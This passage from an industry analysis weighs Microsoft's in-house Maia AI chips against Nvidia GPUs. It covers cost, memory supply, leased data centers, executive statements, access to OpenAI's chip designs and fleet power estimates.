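| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | The same three companies |
| Who reserves factory capacity and memory | The GPU maker | Microsoft |
| Building and power | Microsoft or a landlord | Microsoft or a landlord |

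Microsoft's biggest saving comes from not paying Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, so a GPU that sold for $40,000 would cost Nvidia about $10,000 to supply. A Maia chip that did the same work at the same production cost would save Microsoft the other $30,000, minus what Microsoft spends on design and software.

TSMC makes Maia, and it also makes Nvidia's and AMD's best chips, so Maia wouldn't protect Microsoft's chip supply if an earthquake or a blockade hit Taiwan. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis raised this risk with Nadella on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, arguing that TSMC's Arizona plant doesn't replace any significant share of its production. Nadella replied that companies now have to plan for more resilient supply chains.

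Microsoft also takes on work and risk that Nvidia used to handle. It has to reserve TSMC's production lines long before it knows how many chips it will need. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, Maia 300 uses a 2-nanometer process for computing and a cheaper 3-nanometer process for functions such as moving data. A shortage of either could delay the chip. Microsoft also relies on partners to design its chips. Marvell supplies components, and late requests from OpenAI reportedly helped delay Maia 200.

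Microsoft's dependence grows most clearly in memory. Maia 300 and Nvidia's Rubin both carry 288 gigabytes of HBM4, but Rubin reads its memory about 25% faster. In the earlier decode example, Microsoft would need five Maia 300s to generate about as many tokens as four Rubins, and so would need 25% more HBM4 for the same output. An order of 300,000 Maia 300s takes 2.4 million HBM4 stacks, and Microsoft would have to buy them during a shortage, in competition with Nvidia.

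### Rented data centers

A custom chip also doesn't solve a shortage of buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Microsoft paused more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity that would otherwise have been ready by 2028. Nadella explained on the podcast that Nvidia had begun releasing new generations faster, and that he didn't want to get stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation. He also wanted capacity in more countries.

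Demand then exceeded the capacity Microsoft had built. Within a few weeks in late 2025, it announced deals with Iris Energy, Nebius and Lambda, which are neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI hardware. Nadella said Microsoft would lease buildings, have them built to order or rent "GPUs-as-a-service". Microsoft can install Maia in a building it leases, but when it rents GPUs it gets the provider's hardware, which is usually Nvidia's. In April 2026, for example, the data center company Nscale expanded its Microsoft deal with more than 30,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs in Norway, according to Carroll, editor of the trade site Converge Digest.

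Far larger deals may follow. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) thought it realistic that Microsoft would rent 3 gigawatts of computing capacity from SpaceX, which has committed to Nvidia hardware. At the price they assumed, this would cost $150 billion a year, though Microsoft could probably cancel at 90 days' notice. This was a forecast, but even a deal a tenth that size would add more Nvidia capacity than all the Maia 200 chips made by August could offset.

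### What Microsoft's executives have said

In October 2025, CNBC asked Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, whether the longer-term idea was to have mainly Microsoft silicon in the company's data centers. Scott answered, "Yeah, absolutely," according to a press report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki. "Microsoft silicon" presumably includes the Cobalt processors as well as Maia.

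Some headlines were stronger than Scott's own statements. Windows Central's *Microsoft wants to ditch NVIDIA and AMD chips for in-house custom silicon* also quotes him as saying "We're not religious about what the chips are." According to TrendForce's *Microsoft Vows Greater Push for In-House Chips to Cut NVIDIA Reliance*, Scott told CNBC that Nvidia had offered the best performance for the price for years and that Microsoft was open to "literally anything". Microsoft's immediate concern was getting enough capacity.

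A month later, Nadella was more cautious on the podcast, saying Microsoft wanted to be an excellent partner for Nvidia because "that fleet is life itself". Every model runs on Nvidia's hardware, he said, and customers ask for it. A company with its own accelerator needs its own model to run on it, or has to create demand another way, perhaps by subsidizing it. Nadella compared the plan for Maia with Microsoft's approach to ordinary processors. The company once relied heavily on Intel, then added AMD and later Cobalt, and now uses all three.

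After Maia 200 launched in January 2026, Nadella said Microsoft would keep buying from Nvidia and AMD even though it could integrate vertically, according to Inside Telecom's *Microsoft Launches Maia 200 Chips to Cut Costs*.

Microsoft made its most specific commitment on 12 October 2026, when it said Maia would become the main hardware for running AI across its products, starting in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026). The commitment covers inference for Microsoft's own services, but not training or the servers that Azure customers rent. McCallion (2026), in *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative*, likewise concluded that Microsoft was leaving Nvidia's ecosystem only for some of its AI systems.

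These statements are compatible, because Microsoft can run Copilot mostly on Maia and still buy more GPUs every year for everyone else. The October announcement added a starting date to the long-term hope Scott had expressed.

### Access to OpenAI's chip designs

OpenAI, which has been designing its own accelerator, is another possible source of custom chips for Microsoft. When Dylan Patel asked how much of that program Microsoft could use, Nadella answered, "All of it." The agreement excluded only OpenAI's consumer hardware. Microsoft had also given OpenAI some technology to help start the program. Nadella said Microsoft would first build OpenAI's designs for OpenAI's use and then extend them.

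The agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025 gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's research through 2030 and its models through 2032 (Fortune, 2025). Neither date refers specifically to chips. If the 2030 limit applies to them, Microsoft has time for perhaps two generations, since a new accelerator usually takes at least two years to design. When discussing Microsoft's own models in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (2026), Nadella agreed that time was limited but said Microsoft had five years of access left.

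In November 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought that OpenAI's chip looked much more promising than Maia and that Microsoft might use it to serve OpenAI's models. Reuters reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had unveiled the chip, which it designed with Broadcom. Four months later, Microsoft chose Maia as the main hardware for its products, and Maia 200 was already running OpenAI models. This counts against the prediction, although Microsoft could still use both chips.

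Microsoft would save engineering time by using OpenAI's designs, but it would still have to find production capacity and HBM. It might also have to pay Broadcom, which may own some of the chip's circuits. The kernels that Microsoft has tuned for Maia would need new work to run on OpenAI's chip.

Nadella wants to solve this with a "close loop" in which Microsoft designs its MAI models and chips for each other, as Google does. This would fix a weakness Microsoft had in 2023, when it was designing a chip for models another company controlled. The plan would work only if the MAI models became good enough to handle much of Microsoft's traffic.

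### From 300,000 chips to several gigawatts

The Information reported in August 2026 on the talks with TSMC over more than 300,000 chips. A Microsoft manager wouldn't comment on production plans at the time but said the company ultimately aimed to make gigawatts' worth of Maia chips, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft plans to ramp up AI chip output* (2026). By October, Microsoft planned to deploy "potentially more than a million" Maia 300s in 2027, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

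The two numbers don't necessarily conflict. Unnamed sources gave the first as a minimum during negotiations, and the word "potentially" makes the second closer to an upper limit than a promise. Microsoft also said the multi-gigawatt deployments would start in 2027, so they may finish later.

A Maia 300 rack draws up to 167 kilowatts and holds 96 chips, so each chip accounts for

$$\frac{167\ \text{kW}}{96} \approx 1.74\ \text{kW}$$

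including its share of the switches, ordinary processors and cooling in the rack. The table compares several fleet sizes with the capacity Microsoft contracted in the first seven months or so of 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated this at just over 10 gigawatts, worth about $300 billion, counting its own construction, leases and neocloud deals. The first row takes 50,000 as an example of "tens of thousands" and uses the earlier estimate of 60 kilowatts for a Maia 200 rack.

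| Fleet | Power | Compared with 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Maia 200s | 0.06 GW | 0.6% |
| 300,000 Maia 300s | 0.52 GW | 5% |
| 1 million Maia 300s | 1.74 GW | 17% |
| 1.15 million Maia 300s | 2 GW | 20% |
| 1.72 million Maia 300s | 3 GW | 30% |

Even the smallest fleet that could be called "multi-gigawatt" needs nearly four times as many chips as The Information reported. A million chips would fill about 10,400 racks. To install them all in 2027, Microsoft would have to set up 200 racks a week from January, or 400 a week if production deployments began in July. 50,000 Maia 200s fill about 1,040 racks, which would take about five weeks to install at 200 a week.

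An order of 300,000 Maia 300s would be large by 2024 standards. Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs that year, more than twice Meta's 224,000, according to The Stack. At about 1.2 kilowatts each, including their share of the server's power, those GPUs would draw 0.58 gigawatts, slightly more than the 300,000 Maia chips would. If all the Hoppers were H100s, the Maia chips would have more than three times as much total memory bandwidth.

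But Microsoft now builds on a much larger scale. SemiAnalysis estimates that each of the new Fairwater sites, which Microsoft built for OpenAI, has a GPU building of about 300 megawatts with room for more than 150,000 Nvidia GB200s. Together, the sites will have more than 2 gigawatts, according to the podcast's episode description on Podbean. An order of 300,000 Maia 300s would fill less than two of these buildings, and a million would fill about six.

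Microsoft expected to spend more than $175 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to The Express Tribune, or about $170 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI data center costs about $50 billion per gigawatt, including its hardware. At that price, 0.52 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity would cost $26 billion, or about 15% of Microsoft's spending for the year. The same amount of Maia capacity, measured in gigawatts, should cost less because Microsoft wouldn't pay Nvidia's margin.

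The smaller order would have little effect on Nvidia's sales. Assuming 60% of the $26 billion would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, it would lose about $16 billion. That is a little over two weeks' revenue for its data center business, which took in $89 billion in the three months to July 2026. A million chips would replace more than seven weeks' revenue.

### Can a small number of chips help?

Maia can be useful without replacing most of Microsoft's GPUs. Every Copilot request that runs on Maia could free GPU capacity for a paying customer, and Microsoft is short of capacity. It signed a $250 billion agreement with OpenAI in October 2025, which SemiAnalysis estimates at about 7 gigawatts. In August 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that the agreement had left Microsoft without enough capacity to sell OpenAI's models through Foundry or make full use of them in Copilot.

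SemiAnalysis estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia GB300s could earn OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft more than $100 billion a year in token sales, while renting the hardware costs around $12 billion. If the 50,000 Maia 200s in the table freed the same 60 megawatts of GPUs, Microsoft could earn an extra $6 billion a year. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis' own simulator and assumes customers would buy all the extra tokens at current prices. But even a tenth of that would pay for the $500 million design in the earlier break-even example within a year.

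Maia frees that much only if Microsoft has empty, powered buildings and can't get GPUs to fill them, so that each Maia chip adds capacity. If Microsoft has plenty of GPUs but too few buildings, a Maia rack takes up power that a GPU rack could have used, and Microsoft gains only the difference in efficiency. With the 15% energy saving in the August technical paper, 60 megawatts of Maia 200s do the work of about 71 megawatts of GPUs, so the gain is about 11 megawatts instead of 60.

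Buildings seem to have been the tighter limit in 2026. Most of the capacity Microsoft contracted that year won't be ready until late 2027 or 2028, and SemiAnalysis found that companies were paying a large premium for data centers available sooner. This makes Maia 300's promised efficiency more important than its price. If it produces 40% more tokens per megawatt, 0.52 gigawatts of Maia 300s would produce as many tokens as 0.73 gigawatts of GPUs.

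SemiWiki reported an early claim that Microsoft freed GPUs by moving GPT-3.5 to Maia 100 in 2023. This is doubtful, at least on any useful scale, because Microsoft was still testing the chip at the time.

Maia might also help Microsoft get lower prices from Nvidia. With a 75% margin, Nvidia could cut a price by 5% and still keep a margin of nearly 74%. But threatening to buy fewer GPUs works only if Nvidia would lose sales, and during a shortage it can sell the same GPUs to someone else. Nvidia may even reward customers for not having an alternative. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to help finance SpaceX's purchases, and suspects that this is why SpaceX lost interest in AMD's chips and Google's TPUs. It is plausible that Maia helps Microsoft negotiate lower prices, but this is unproven because the prices are secret.

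### Work that stays on Nvidia

In November 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that Microsoft was "dead last" among the hyperscalers in custom chips and "not even trying to catch up". With its October 2026 plans to deploy a million chips, Microsoft is now trying to catch up. But a large part of its AI business would stay on Nvidia chips even if the plans succeeded.

OpenAI's contract is the largest example. OpenAI rents the infrastructure, so Microsoft can't simply move the work to Maia as it can with Copilot. A million Maia 300s would draw only a quarter of the 7 gigawatts in SemiAnalysis' estimate. Claude on Azure also launched on Nvidia's GB300, and no agreement to run it on Maia has become public.

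Developing its own models makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, but it may also increase its need for Nvidia's hardware. Microsoft trained its first large MAI text model on 15,000 H100s, and SemiAnalysis expected its spending on computing for such models to approach $16 billion a year within a few years. At $12 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 1.3 gigawatts, two and a half times as much as 300,000 Maia 300s would use. Since Microsoft designed Maia for inference, most of the training will presumably run on GPUs.

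Maia also competes with the GPUs Microsoft already owns. Nadella said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the biggest competitor for any new accelerator is the previous generation of Nvidia. Those older GPUs are already paid for, and SemiAnalysis puts the running costs of an H100, without the purchase price, at 30 to 40 cents an hour. In the decode example, with parameters stored in four bits, an H100 can generate about 1,260 tokens per second, or 13 million tokens per dollar at 35 cents an hour. Maia 200 generates 5,330 tokens per second, but at the $1.46 an hour implied by Microsoft's performance-per-dollar claim, it also produces 13 million tokens per dollar.

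Replacing a working H100 with a Maia 200 would therefore save nothing in this example, unless the site was short of power. At such a site, Maia would be much better because it produces about four times as many tokens per watt. SemiAnalysis says some hyperscalers have already made room for newer chips by removing old GPUs that still earned money. At sites with enough power, Maia will mostly replace GPUs that Microsoft would otherwise have bought, and the existing Nvidia fleet will shrink only as it ages.

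### Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon have gone much further. On the podcast, Dylan Patel estimated that Google would make five to seven million of its TPUs and Amazon three to five million of its own chips over the products' lifetimes, and said Microsoft's orders were far smaller. Business Standard reported in August 2026 that the Maia line is widely seen as less mature than its rivals' chips, which already power many AI services.

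Chip counts understate the size of Microsoft's plan, because one Maia 300 has as much memory bandwidth as 2.4 of Google's TPU v7s or 3.7 of Amazon's Trainium3s. A million Maia 300s would be a substantial inference fleet by 2026 standards, though both rivals will have newer chips by the time Microsoft has installed them. Google also uses TPUs in place of GPUs to train its own models, work for which Microsoft relies on Nvidia.

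Yet both companies still buy from Nvidia, as Nadella pointed out, because their cloud customers want its GPUs. Microsoft will probably keep buying from Nvidia too, and its purchases could rise even as Nvidia's share of its hardware falls. If Microsoft installed 5 gigawatts of accelerators in one year, including a million Maia 300s, Maia would supply about 35% of the new capacity, far more than in 2026. Nvidia and AMD would supply the other 3.3 gigawatts, more than five times the power of all the Hopper GPUs that Microsoft bought in 2024.
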